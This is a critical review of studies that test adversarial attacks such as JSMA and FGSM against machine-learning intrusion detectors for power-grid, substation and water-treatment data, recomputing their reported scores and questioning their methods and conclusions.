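The journal version adds a description of the grey-box attacker, a chief network engineer with administrator access to the plant's network. The attacker's motives include preparing later attacks and telling competitors how to evade the detector. The description explains how the insider could get the data to train a surrogate, but not how they would change dozens of measurements on their way to the detector, which takes more than the ability to read them.

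### Why did the scores fall before the attack?

Even before any attack, both models lost most of their apparent skill on the held-out test records. The random forest's weighted F1 was only 0.67 and J48's was 0.66, while a classifier that raised the alarm on every record would score 0.59.

That shouldn't happen with a random split. Alihodžić and colleagues also split the records at random, and their random forest kept a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the test set. Macro-F1 gives the two classes equal weight. Their figures correspond to a weighted F1 of about 0.91.

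*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, by Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), suggests an explanation. The dataset comes as 15 files, in which neighbouring rows are often nearly identical. When they split the rows at random, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training set, and their best model, an ensemble of trees, scored a macro-F1 of 0.905. When they kept whole files out of training, the same kind of model scored 0.594 and labelled most natural events as attacks.

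Anthi and colleagues' models behaved like the ones tested on unfamiliar files. The preprint's figures imply a macro-F1 of about 0.58 for both models, and both raised the alarm on most benign records. One possible explanation is that the split was not random in practice. The training and test sets contain exactly 60% and 40% of the rows, so the researchers did not simply assign whole files to each set. But they could have joined the files and cut the table at the 60% mark without shuffling it, which would produce those sizes and put almost all the test rows in files the models had never seen. Alternatively, the researchers may have rescaled the two sets separately, which would shift the test values relative to the trees' thresholds. Neither version of the paper gives enough detail to tell whether either explanation is right.

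If the first explanation is right, the cross-validation scores of 0.93 and 0.87 mostly reflect the models' ability to recognise near-copies, and 0.67 and 0.66 are better estimates of their performance on new data. In either case, the attack experiments tested two weak detectors.

### Recomputing the damage

Anthi and colleagues report that the F1 score fell by up to 16 percentage points for the random forest and 20 for J48. Their preprint includes confusion matrices for four attacks, which readers can use to check these numbers and calculate the miss rates.

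For the random forest at θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, the matrix is:

| | Labelled normal | Labelled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,840 | 6,149 |
| Malicious, altered by JSMA | 9,732 | 12,630 |

The model labelled 12,572 records normal, of which 2,840 really were. For the normal class, precision was 0.23, recall was 0.32 and F1 was 0.26. For the attack class, precision was 0.67, recall was 0.56 and F1 was 0.61. Weighting the two F1 scores by the 8,989 normal and 22,362 attack records gives 0.51. This is 16 points below 0.67, as reported, although the text of the preprint gives the score as 0.57.

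The same calculation for all four matrices gives:

| Model | θ | γ | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 43.5% | 68.4% | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% | 68.4% | 0.74 |
| J48 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 55.1% | 59.3% | 0.46 |
| J48 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 18.3% | 59.3% | 0.69 |

The false-alarm rates do not depend on the settings, because the attack did not alter the benign records. Anthi and colleagues nevertheless describe a significant increase in false positives. They explain that these are malicious records the model labelled benign, which their own earlier definitions class as false negatives.

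The preprint's matrix labelled as the original test set cannot be the pre-attack baseline for these results, so it cannot show how much the attack raised the miss rate. It covers 47,026 records, the size of the training set, and its benign and malicious totals are exactly those left after removing the 31,351 test records. Its weighted F1 for J48 is 0.88, close to the cross-validation score and far from the 0.66 reported for the test set. A reader who used it as the baseline would conclude that JSMA raised J48's miss rate from 8% to 55% and its false-alarm rate from 23% to 59%.

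The reported F1 scores give a better estimate. If the models labelled the benign records the same way before and after the attack, as they should have, the random forest's score of 0.67 implies that it originally missed about 16% of the attacks, and J48's score of 0.66 implies that it missed about 24%. If these inferred rates are right, JSMA at the worst settings raised the miss rate by about 27 percentage points for the random forest and 31 for J48.

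At those settings, both models did worse than random guessing, because they flagged a smaller share of the altered attacks than of the benign records. The random forest flagged 56% of the altered attacks and 68% of the benign records, and J48 flagged 45% and 59%.

### The settings that helped the defender

At other settings, the attack improved detection. At θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the random forest missed only 4.6% of the altered attacks, compared with roughly 16% before. Its F1 score rose for most of the combinations of θ and γ tested. J48's score fell for most combinations but rose to 0.69 for two of them.

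In this experiment, a higher F1 score is always bad for the attacker, whose aim is to have malicious records labelled benign, although Anthi and colleagues remark that it is not necessarily bad. The benign row is fixed, so each additional missed attack lowers the F1 score of both classes, and the weighted score can rise only if the model catches more attacks.

There are two likely reasons for the rises. First, changes that move a record towards "normal" for the surrogate can move it further into a region that a tree labels "attack", as in the example with the current. Second, the researchers may not have named "normal" as the target class (neither version states whether they did), in which case CleverHans would have made the attacks that the surrogate had missed look more like attacks.

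The drops of 16 and 20 points therefore apply to an attacker who happens to choose the right settings. The researchers found those settings by trying many combinations on the real targets and scoring the results against the true labels. The grey-box attacker they describe cannot do this without access to the detector's answers. If that attacker chose settings at random, the attack would more likely have helped the random forest than harmed it. The worst case is still useful to a defender, who can't count on the attacker being unlucky, but it doesn't show what a typical attack would do.

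### What θ and γ meant

Both versions describe θ as the percentage of features to change and γ as the amount of noise. CleverHans, which the researchers used, defines them the other way round. The difference matters for anyone who wants to know what the attacker has to control. With 128 features, the limits at the worst settings are:

| Worst setting | With the library's definitions | With the definitions in the text |
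|---|---|---|
| Random forest: θ = 0.2, γ = 0.4 | Up to 50 features, by 0.2 each | Up to 24 features, by 0.4 each |
| J48: θ = 0.1, γ = 0.3 | Up to 38 features, by 0.1 each | Up to 12 features, by 0.3 each |

Neither version reports how many features JSMA actually changed.

The preprint includes an example of one malicious record before and after the attack:

| Measurement | Original | θ = γ = 0.1 | θ = γ = 0.9 |
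|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage angle at relay 1 | 0.764515 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| Rate of change of frequency at relay 2 | 0.361399 | 0.361 | 0.538 |
| Sequence component of the current at relay 2 | 0.008482 | 0.00848 | 0.0086 |
| Current in one phase at relay 3 | 0.026826 | 0.0268 | 0.0268 |

The example cannot show which definition is right, because θ equals γ in both altered rows. In the row where both are 0.1, all four values are the originals rounded to three significant digits. JSMA probably changed none of them, since a single step would have added 0.1.

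With a step of 0.9, the voltage angle reached the top of its range, as expected. The frequency value should also have risen to 1 under either definition, but it stopped at 0.538. The sequence component moved by about 0.0001. Something other than a single JSMA step must have affected these values, perhaps another rescaling.

The journal version has a similar example, again with θ equal to γ. Anthi and colleagues present the change from 0.7645 to 0.7650 as the effect of the attack, although this too looks like rounding. In explaining the example, they associate a higher θ with larger changes and a higher γ with more changed features, which agrees with the library but contradicts their own description of the algorithm. Since they ran the library's code, they probably used its definitions. If so, the attacks on the random forest could have changed up to 50 of the 128 columns, which weakens the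 argument that JSMA is realistic because it changes only a small share of the features.

### What changed in the journal version

In the preprint, attacks made up 71% of both the training and test sets. For the journal version, Anthi and colleagues balanced the training set, with 13,725 records of each class. They also removed most of the attacks from the test set, so that benign records would outnumber malicious ones, as in related studies. The benign test records stayed the same in number:

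| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Benign test records | 8,989 | 8,989 |
| Malicious test records | 22,362 | 3,596 |
| F1 before the attack, random forest and J48 | 0.67 and 0.66 | 0.61 and 0.60 |
| Reported fall at the worst settings | 16 and 20 points | 6 and 11 points |

The malicious count comes from the confusion matrices; the text gives 3,560.

This time the original matrix does describe the test set, so the miss rate before the attack needs no inference. The matrices for the altered records contain a different slip. Their benign rows appear to have changed places, with J48's counts under the random forest and the reverse. Exchanging them makes the random forest's score at its worst setting 0.55 and J48's best score 0.63, as the text states. As printed, the matrices give 0.53 and 0.65. The miss rates are the same either way:

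| Model | Miss rate before | At the worst setting | At a setting that backfired | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 46.3% | 66.5% | 38.7% | 38.2% |
| J48 | 44.0% | 72.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% |

The worst setting for the random forest is again θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, but for J48 it is now θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. With the corrected benign row, J48's score at that setting is 0.51, a fall of about 8 points rather than the reported 11.

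The reported falls in weighted F1 are less than half as large as in the preprint, mostly because attacks now make up only 29% of the test set. JSMA's effect on the miss rate shrank much less. It raised the rate by 20 points for the random forest and 29 for J48, compared with about 27 and 31 in the preprint.

Balancing the training set lowered the false-alarm rates, but the models missed many more attacks and were no better as detectors. For both models in both versions, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate before the adversarial attack add up to roughly 85%, compared with 100% for a detector that raises alarms at random, whatever its alarm rate. J48's weighted F1 of 0.60 is no better than a detector that never raises an alarm would score on this test set.

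Anthi and colleagues conclude that the random forest is more robust than the decision tree. The miss rates only weakly support this. At the worst settings, the random forest missed fewer attacks in both versions, and its miss rate rose less. But in the preprint it also flagged more of the benign records, and a model that raises more alarms tends to catch more attacks. Both comparisons use the same dataset and testbed.

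### Adversarial training

As a defence, Anthi and colleagues retrained each model with some of the altered records, correctly labelled as attacks. In the preprint, they randomly chose 20% of the altered test records (about 4,470) from the setting that had reduced that model's performance most, and added them to the original training set. They then tested the retrained models on the remaining altered records from all the settings.

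After retraining, the random forest improved at every setting, while J48 improved significantly at only about 30% of them. The study highlights scores of 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for J48, and describes these as gains of 2 and 11 points. It measures those gains from the best scores under attack before retraining, which were 0.74 and 0.69; the worst were 0.51 and 0.46. Comparing the old and new models at the same setting would be more useful.

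The new scores are consistent with models that catch every altered attack but raise false alarms at the same rate as before. For such models, the confusion matrices imply a weighted F1 of 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for J48, exactly the reported values. If so, retraining removed the misses at those settings, but the random forest still flagged 68% of the benign records and J48 still flagged 59%. This is an inference, because neither version includes a confusion matrix for the retrained models.

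Even perfect detection of the altered attacks would not show that the models had learned to resist JSMA, because the records added for retraining came from the same test set and the same generator as the records used to evaluate the defence. Each sampled attack also exists in versions made with other settings, so a model may have been retrained on an attack altered with θ = 0.2 and then tested on the same attack altered with θ = 0.3, with most of its 128 values unchanged. Anthi and colleagues call the evaluation samples "unseen" but do not mention removing these other versions.

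The near-copies in the dataset make the problem worse. Islam and Shihavuddin found that a test row's near-copy is almost always within ten positions of it in the same file. A random 20% sample has a 59% chance of including at least one of a given row's four nearest neighbours. If the original training set contained few rows from the test files, as the low scores suggest, retraining gave the models their first substantial data from those files, and this alone could have improved their scores.

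Adding the same number of unaltered attacks from the test files, and checking whether the scores rise as much, would easily separate the two effects. A stricter test would generate the added adversarial records only from the training set and keep the test records, altered or not, out of training. Neither version of the study includes these checks. The researchers also did not test an attacker who responds by training a new surrogate to imitate the retrained detector.

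In the journal version, Anthi and colleagues reduced the sample to 10%, repeated the procedure with ten random samples and averaged the results. They also excluded the setting used for training from the evaluation. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one sample, but the added records still come from the test set.

The highlighted scores are again 0.76 and 0.80, which is odd because the training and test sets are new. At the journal version's false-alarm rates, a random forest that caught every attack would score only 0.74, and a J48 model only 0.71. The retrained models could have scored higher only by raising fewer false alarms. Adding only attacks to the training set would normally lead to more false alarms, so the two figures may have been carried over from the preprint.

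## Repeat studies on power-grid and substation data

Three later groups used both FGSM and JSMA to attack detectors built on the same miniature grid that Anthi and colleagues had used. Their JSMA results differ even in direction. A random forest lost 21 points of accuracy in one study and about 9 points of F1 in another, but gained about 5 points of F1 in the third. Two of the groups share an author, Rodrigo Miani, so the studies are not fully independent.

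### How much data the attacker steals

Silva, Miani and Zarpelão (2023), in *Investigando o Impacto de Amostras Adversárias na Detecção de Intrusões*, trained a random forest, a decision tree and a neural network on 60% of the grid records and tested them on the rest. They call the tree J48, but they built it with scikit-learn, a Python library whose trees use a different algorithm. They assume an attacker who can read the training data and alter measurements on their way to the detector. The attacker trains a surrogate neural network on the training data and uses CleverHans to attack that network. The researchers varied ε, θ and γ from 0.1 to 0.9 and retrained the surrogate for every setting.

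The attacker alters only the rows that the surrogate labels as attacks, whatever their true labels. JSMA therefore always pushes rows towards "normal", even if the user names no target class. However, some of the altered rows are benign. The target network had a precision of 87%, so if the surrogate was about as good, roughly 13% of the altered rows were false alarms. Pushing those towards "normal" can correct the target's mistakes and so hide part of the damage done by the attack. A real intruder would not need a surrogate to choose the rows, because they would know when their own attack was running.

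Silva and colleagues measured damage as severity, which is 1 minus the F1 score after the attack divided by the F1 score before it. These are the averages over all settings and all amounts of stolen data:

| Target | F1 before | Severity of JSMA | Severity of FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Decision tree | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

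A severity of 0.09 understates the damage, because F1 here covers only the attack class, and a detector that always raised the alarm would score 0.83. The forest originally missed about 2% of the attacks. If its false alarms stayed the same, the fall in F1 from 0.96 to 0.87 means that it then missed roughly 18%. On the same assumption, the neural network's miss rate would have risen from 10% to about 45%.

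Silva and colleagues conclude that FGSM is slightly more severe, while JSMA is less invasive and possibly harder to detect. They did not test whether a defender could detect either attack. Their averages also compare attackers who can change the data by very different amounts. At ε = 0.9, FGSM can move all 128 columns by nine tenths of their range.

Both attacks did the most damage when the target was a neural network like the surrogate. Silva and colleagues call this case white-box, but the attacker still trains a separate network and never sees the target's weights. They attribute the extra damage to the match between the two models. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the target as well as the attacker's knowledge, so the damage may be greater because neural networks are easier to fool than trees on this data.

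Silva and colleagues then reduced the stolen data from 60% of the dataset, the target's entire training set, to 10%, or about 7,800 rows. FGSM did similar damage with 60%, 50% and 40%. With less data, it weakened sharply against the neural network and slightly against the forest, and showed no clear trend against the tree. JSMA weakened sooner than FGSM against the neural network, perhaps because it needs varied data to find the features that matter. Against the forest and the tree, JSMA did more damage when the attacker had less data, and the researchers found no clear reason for this.

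The choice of rows may partly explain this result. The surrogate determines which rows the attacker alters, so a worse surrogate may lead the attacker to alter more of them. About 71% of the records are attacks, and a network with little training data may label most records as attacks. Severity could then rise even if each altered row were no more deceptive than before. The paper does not report how many rows the attacker altered, which would show whether this happened.

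### Seven classifiers and a simulated substation

In 2024, Silva Júnior, Quincozes and colleagues compared seven classifiers in *Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Against Adversarial Attacks*. Three were single models: a decision tree, a support vector machine, and k-nearest neighbours, which gives a row the most common label among the training rows most similar to it. The other four were tree ensembles: a random forest, gradient boosting, AdaBoost and XGBoost. The last three are boosting methods, which add trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

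The attacker trained a neural network on the target's whole training set, which had equal numbers of benign and attack rows, and then altered the attack rows in the test set. The attacker used ART to run JSMA with θ = γ = 0.1 and FGSM with ε = 0.08. On the grid data, γ = 0.1 lets JSMA change up to 12 of the 128 columns.

A second dataset describes messages inside an electrical substation, where devices use a protocol called GOOSE to announce events such as faults. Realistic data on attacks against such networks are scarce, so Silvio Quincozes and colleagues wrote *ERENO* (2022), a program that simulates the traffic. They modelled an existing Brazilian transmission line and generated more than 4.4 gigabytes of data covering seven types of attack. Silva Júnior and colleagues used 79,991 malicious and 19,998 benign messages, with 69 features each.

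On the grid data, JSMA raised the random forest's F1 from about 90% to about 95%. Gradient boosting and the support vector machine also improved. The decision tree, XGBoost, k-nearest neighbours and AdaBoost got worse, though AdaBoost only slightly. FGSM harmed the ensembles more than JSMA did, and all four declined. On the substation data, neither attack hurt any ensemble. All four improved under JSMA and reached about 99% under FGSM.

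As in the 2020 study, the attacker altered only the attack rows, so a higher F1 means the classifier caught more attacks. For example, a random forest that misses 10% of the grid attacks and raises a false alarm on 26% of the benign rows has an F1 of 0.90. If it catches every altered attack, its F1 rises to 0.95.

The substation F1 scores can be converted to miss rates in the same way, if the test set kept the dataset's 80% share of attacks. The ensembles' average F1 was 0.89 on unmodified data, 0.93 under JSMA and 0.99 under FGSM. On that assumption, their miss rate fell from about 20% to about 12% under JSMA and almost to zero under FGSM, so both methods made intrusions easier to detect.

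Silva Júnior and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the better choice for such systems, but this is less impressive when the results are compared with a detector that always raises the alarm. That detector would have an F1 of 0.83 on the grid data and 0.89 on the substation data. Before any attack, the support vector machine, gradient boosting and AdaBoost all scored 70% or less on the grid data, and the ensembles' average on the substation data was no better than the always-on detector's score.

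One sentence in the paper mentions retraining with the adversarial samples, which would easily explain the improvements. However, the paper's list of steps includes no retraining, and its results section describes the models as attacked after the initial tests. Adversarial records that fool a neural network can also improve a decision tree's results without retraining.

### How an attack can help the detector

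Suppose a detector uses two rescaled features, current and voltage. The attacker's surrogate has learned that attacks usually come with a low current. Its logit for "attack" is

z = 2.4 − 5 × current + voltage

with the logit for "normal" fixed at 0, and it labels a row "attack" when z is above 0. The target is a decision tree that has learned a narrower rule. It labels a row "normal" only if the current is between 0.25 and 0.55 and the voltage is at least 0.3.

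Let JSMA raise single features by θ = 0.2, using slopes of the probabilities. Raising the voltage would make "attack" more likely, so the attack always picks the current and stops when the surrogate answers "normal". These are the results for three attack records:

| Record | Current and voltage before | Tree's label before | Current and voltage after | Surrogate's attack probability | Tree's label after |
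|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.5 | normal | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.71 → 0.48 | attack |
| B | 0.3, 0.2 | attack | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.75 → 0.29 | attack |
| C | 0.2, 0.5 | attack | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.87 → 0.48 | attack |

After the attack, the surrogate labels all three records "normal", but the tree detects all three, up from two before the attack. Record A was already evading the tree, and JSMA moved it out of the region that the tree labels "normal". Record C would have evaded the tree after one step, at a current of 0.4, but the surrogate still labelled it "attack" there, so JSMA took another step and moved it past the tree's "normal" region.

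A smaller step would not help, because at a voltage of 0.5 the surrogate's label changes only when the current passes 0.58, and the tree labels everything above 0.55 as an attack. The attacker would need a surrogate whose boundary lies closer to the tree's, or feedback from the tree.

Real surrogates can go wrong in the same way, even though they are not straight lines. If the training data contain few rows with a high current, a network may continue the trend it learned elsewhere, while a tree may have used a separate threshold to split off those rows. FGSM changes every column at once, which can move a row even further from any normal record. That could explain why the ensembles caught almost every substation message altered by FGSM, although Silva Júnior and colleagues did not test this explanation.

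Like the 2020 study, the paper does not say whether the researchers set "normal" as the target class. If they did not, ART would have made the attacks the surrogate missed easier to recognise.

### Forty-five settings and a single run of each

The first author's master's dissertation, *Análise do impacto de ataques adversários na detecção de intrusão* (Silva Junior, 2024), extends the experiment by varying θ from 0.1 to 0.9 and γ from 0.1 to 0.5. All 45 combinations lowered the decision tree's F1 on the grid data, from 0.85 to between 0.58 and 0.79.

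The scores follow no clear pattern. At a step size of θ = 0.7, raising the budget γ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the tree's score from 0.76 to 0.58, but at θ = 0.8 the same change lowered it by only about 0.01. Averaged over all step sizes, the score was between 0.72 and 0.75 for every budget, although the largest budget allows JSMA to change 64 columns and the smallest only 12. This is probably because JSMA stops when the surrogate's prediction changes, usually long before it has used the budget. If so, the five budgets at each step size are nearly repeats of the same experiment, and the differences between them are mostly chance.

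The FGSM results are just as erratic:

| ε | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The forest's score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 when every column was moved by 0.09 instead of 0.08. A tree's thresholds can cause some sudden changes, but they seem unlikely to explain a jump this large. Something besides the setting probably varied between runs, such as the surrogate's random starting weights. Silva Junior lists repeated runs as future work. Until someone does them, the forest's 5-point gain under JSMA is weak evidence that the attack helps it in general.

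The improvement on the substation data is more convincing because it appears at every setting. The decision tree's lowest score there was 0.93, above its no-attack baseline of 0.91, yet the dissertation calls the setting that produced this score the most damaging one. The forest's average was 0.94 at θ = 0.1 and between 0.97 and 0.99 at every larger step. This pattern is expected if overshooting is the cause, since larger steps move a record further past the surrogate's boundary.

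The strength of the attack on the substation data is uncertain because the dissertation reports 69 features but lists only 33. With γ = 0.1, ART would change at most six features out of 69, or two out of 33.

Halving the stolen data made FGSM more harmful on the grid data. The ensembles' average F1 under attack fell from 65% to 59%, and the single models' from 74% to 71%. JSMA became slightly less harmful to both groups. Silva and colleagues had found the opposite, with FGSM weakening against the forest and JSMA growing stronger against both tree models. Because the differences are small and the runs were not repeated, neither study establishes how much data an attacker needs.

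Silva Junior also tested adversarial training, replacing 10% of the attack rows in the training set with altered ones. The average F1 scores on the grid data were:

| Altered rows in training | Attack on the test set | Single models | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 77% | 78% |
| None | JSMA | 74% | 78% |
| None | FGSM | 74% | 65% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 86% | 97% |
| JSMA | FGSM | 67% | 61% |
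| FGSM | FGSM | 82% | 97% |
| FGSM | JSMA | 90% | 98% |

Training on FGSM records helped against both attacks, while training on JSMA records helped only against JSMA and made the models more vulnerable to FGSM. FGSM changes almost every column, so training on its records may help a model recognise many kinds of alteration, including the few that JSMA makes.

The retrained ensembles scored about 20 points higher on altered attacks than the original ones had on unaltered attacks. This suggests that they learned to recognise the alteration itself. Only attack rows were altered, in both training and testing, so any trace of alteration identified a row as an attack. The dissertation does not report how well the retrained models detect unaltered attacks, the kind they would mostly face in a plant.

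### An insider with five kinds of power

In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025) try to make the attacker more realistic. They criticise earlier studies for assuming full knowledge of the target, for letting the attacker change any number of features, and for ignoring the limits that keep altered traffic valid. Their own attacker closely resembles the insider in the journal version of Anthi and colleagues' paper, with administrator access and the same motives.

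They describe this attacker with a scheme from Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which divides an attacker's power over a detector into five elements:

| Element | What it covers | The insider's power |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading or changing the data used to train the detector | Can collect similar data from the network |
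| Feature set | Knowing which features the detector uses | Full knowledge |
| Detection model | Knowing the trained model | No knowledge of the algorithm's configuration |
| Oracle | Seeing how the detector responds to chosen inputs | No queries |
| Manipulation depth | Changing the real traffic, or only the feature values | Said to work on real traffic |

The scheme shows where the other experiments made the attack easier. Anthi and colleagues used the target's scores to choose the most damaging attack settings, which amounts to having an oracle. Silva and colleagues gave the attacker the target's own training rows. Mutua and colleagues instead split the grid data in half and trained the attacker's and defender's models on different halves.

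The experiment falls short of its description on the point in the table's last row. Mutua and colleagues report that their attack respects the limits of real traffic, but they don't list which features the attacker may not change or what rules an altered record must satisfy. In their threat model, the detector analyses summaries of network traffic from a router, but the dataset consists mostly of electrical measurements. In their example of an altered record, JSMA raises the frequency readings at all four relays from about 60 hertz to more than 62 at the strongest setting.

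They trained a random forest, XGBoost and naive Bayes, which estimates each feature's contribution separately and combines them as if the features were independent. They used ART for both attacks. These are the accuracies:

| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.45 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
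| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

JSMA did more damage than the strongest FGSM attack, though Mutua and colleagues do not give the θ and γ they used for these results. They note that naive Bayes was affected most and suggest that it is more sensitive. Naive Bayes was also barely better than guessing before the attack, if the test set was evenly split as they describe.

The paper uses recall as the detection rate, but without an attack, recall equals accuracy to four decimal places for all three models. This suggests that recall is averaged over both classes and so does not show the share of attacks caught. The change in the miss rate can be estimated from accuracy, because the attacker altered only the malicious half of the test set. Each percentage point of lost accuracy therefore adds two points to the miss rate, so JSMA raised it by about 41 points for the forest and 47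 for XGBoost. If the test set instead kept the original 71% share of attacks, the increases would be about 29 and 33 points.

The reported scores give some reason to doubt the even split. At ε = 0.001, the forest's accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.83, but its F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.67. On an evenly split test set, an accuracy of 0.83 means an F1 of at least 0.79 for each class.

A larger gap is that the paper does not explain how JSMA worked on the random forest and XGBoost, which have no useful gradients. Mutua and colleagues write that the attacker generated adversarial records for each of the three models and then passed them to the others. The attack may have used a neural network as a surrogate, but the paper does not describe one. Without that detail, nobody can repeat the attack or tell why it transferred so well.

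### What could account for the opposite results

The three experiments share a dataset but differ in nearly everything else that could affect transfer:

| | Silva and colleagues | Silva Júnior and colleagues | Mutua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | CleverHans | ART | ART |
| Surrogate | Neural network | Neural network | Unclear |
| Surrogate's data | All or part of the target's training data | The target's training set | A separate half of the dataset |
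| Attacks in the target's training set | About 71% | 50% | 50% |
| Rows altered | Those the surrogate labels "attack" | All attacks | All attacks |
| θ and γ | Average over 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | Not stated |
| Random forest under JSMA | F1 from 0.96 to 0.87 | F1 from 0.90 to 0.95 | Accuracy from 0.85 to 0.64 |

JSMA can help a detector only by exposing attacks that the detector had missed. The forest of Silva and colleagues missed only 2%, so JSMA could lower its detection rate but barely raise it. The forest of Silva Júnior and colleagues was trained on equal numbers of benign and attack rows, which makes a model less likely to flag a row as an attack, so it probably missed more attacks before JSMA was applied.

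The studies also differed in which rows they altered. Silva and colleagues altered only rows that the surrogate labelled as attacks, so every change pushed towards "normal". Silva Júnior and colleagues altered all the attacks, including those the surrogate had missed, and ART may have pushed these the wrong way. Together with the previous difference, this could explain why JSMA harmed one forest and helped the other, even if the surrogates were equally good.

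They do not explain the results of Mutua and colleagues, who also used ART, trained on balanced classes and altered all the attacks, but whose forest's accuracy collapsed. Mutua and colleagues may have used much larger values of θ and γ, but Silva Junior's tests on the decision tree provide little evidence that larger values do more damage. Better explanations would be that their surrogate happened to resemble the forest more closely, or that the result was due to chance, since the dissertation's scores for the same model vary by 20 points or more between similar settings.

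Rerunning all three designs would separate most of these explanations if every run used "normal" as the fixed target, a dozen surrogates per setting and the miss rate as the outcome. The reruns would also need to hold whole files of the grid data out of training, because near-copies of the test rows in the training set may have inflated Silva and colleagues' baseline of 0.96.

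## Two water-treatment studies

Two studies extended the use of JSMA from power grids to water treatment, but for opposite purposes. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, altered test records to make detectors fail. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, added altered records to the training data to improve detectors.

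### A simulated chlorination plant

Moradpoor and colleagues took their data from the Virtual Napier Water Treatment System, a computer model of a plant that adds chlorine to drinking water. Robles Durazno, Moradpoor and colleagues introduced the model in *VNWTS*. They built it while a Covid lockdown kept them away from their physical test rig. In the model, cold water represents untreated water and hot water represents chlorine, so the temperature in the tank reflects the dose. A software copy of a Siemens controller runs one pump for the cold water and another for the hot. A week of water demand for a small city, modelled on British energy use, determines how far a valve opens.

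The controller keeps its input and output values at fixed places in memory, where an intruder can overwrite them. The simulated attacks exploit this to change the target tank level, change the target temperature, or tamper with several sensors. The researchers kept 120,000 of the 3.13 million records, 60,000 of them benign and 20,000 from each type of attack. They used 80% for training and 20% for testing.

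Each record had eight features: the two flow rates, the temperature, the tank level, and the voltage and current of each pump. Based on three standard feature-ranking methods, the researchers kept only the temperature, the tank level, the cold flow rate and the voltage of the cold-water pump. The study is about detecting attacks from a plant's energy use, but the detectors used only one of the four electrical features. They also had no direct measurements of the hot-water pump, which delivers the simulated chlorine.

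The training set holds 48,007 of the benign records, not exactly 48,000, which suggests that the researchers split the data at random. If they did, the test records come from the same attack episodes as the training records, and good scores on them may not carry over to new attacks.

Moradpoor and colleagues used ART to run FGSM and JSMA against a neural network with three small hidden layers and a logistic regression model, the same kind of model as the four-feature detector worked by hand earlier. They also trained a support vector machine but tested it only against poisoning, by flipping labels in the training data.

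### What the AUC shows

The study summarises each detector by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-alarm rate at every alarm threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack record a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means normal records tend to score higher than attack records.

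| Model | No attack | JSMA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it can stay high even when an attack evades detection at the one threshold a plant uses. Suppose three attack records score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three normal records score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An intruder alters the attack records until they score 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47. The AUC is still 1 because every attack record outranks every normal one, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now misses all three attacks. This outcome is realistic when JSMA alters only attack records, since it normally stops just past the decision boundary.

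If JSMA also pushes the normal records up to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the AUC drops to 0. Moradpoor and colleagues created each new test set from the entire original test set, so they apparently altered both classes. If so, their AUCs reflect both missed attacks and false alarms that an intruder would have little reason to cause.

They conclude that the neural network resists both attacks better than logistic regression, whose accuracy fell faster. Moradpoor, Maglaras and colleagues (2023) had reached the same conclusion with the same kinds of models and attacks in *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection Approach*. The AUCs do not support this conclusion for JSMA, which lowered the neural network's AUC by 0.27 and logistic regression's by only 0.05, leaving the two models almost level.

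Logistic regression had less performance to lose, because it already misclassified at least 24% of one class before any adversarial attack. It made only 12 errors on the other class, labelling a share of 0.999 correctly, and its AUC was 0.755. Every correctly labelled attack record outranks every correctly labelled normal one, so the AUC cannot be lower than the product of the correctly labelled shares of the two classes. The correctly labelled share of the first class was therefore at most 0.756.

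FGSM probably hurt logistic regression more than JSMA did because FGSM changes all four readings, whereas JSMA starts with the same two for every record with the same target class. It keeps selecting that pair until one of the two reaches the end of its range. The study tested both attacks at a range of strengths but does not report which strengths produced the AUCs, so it may also have compared a strong FGSM attack with a weak JSMA attack.

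### A budget of less than one feature

The paper's description of JSMA's settings changes between sections. In the methods section, the feature budget is fixed at 0.1 and the perturbation rate varies from 0.02 to 0.2, but in the results section, the share of features varies over that range instead.

Neither version makes sense with four features. JSMA changes features in pairs, so it needs a budget of at least 50%, but 10% allows only 0.4 of a feature and 20% allows 0.8. Under ART's budget rule, the attack should have returned every record unchanged. Even with all eight original features, a 20% budget would allow only 1.6 features.

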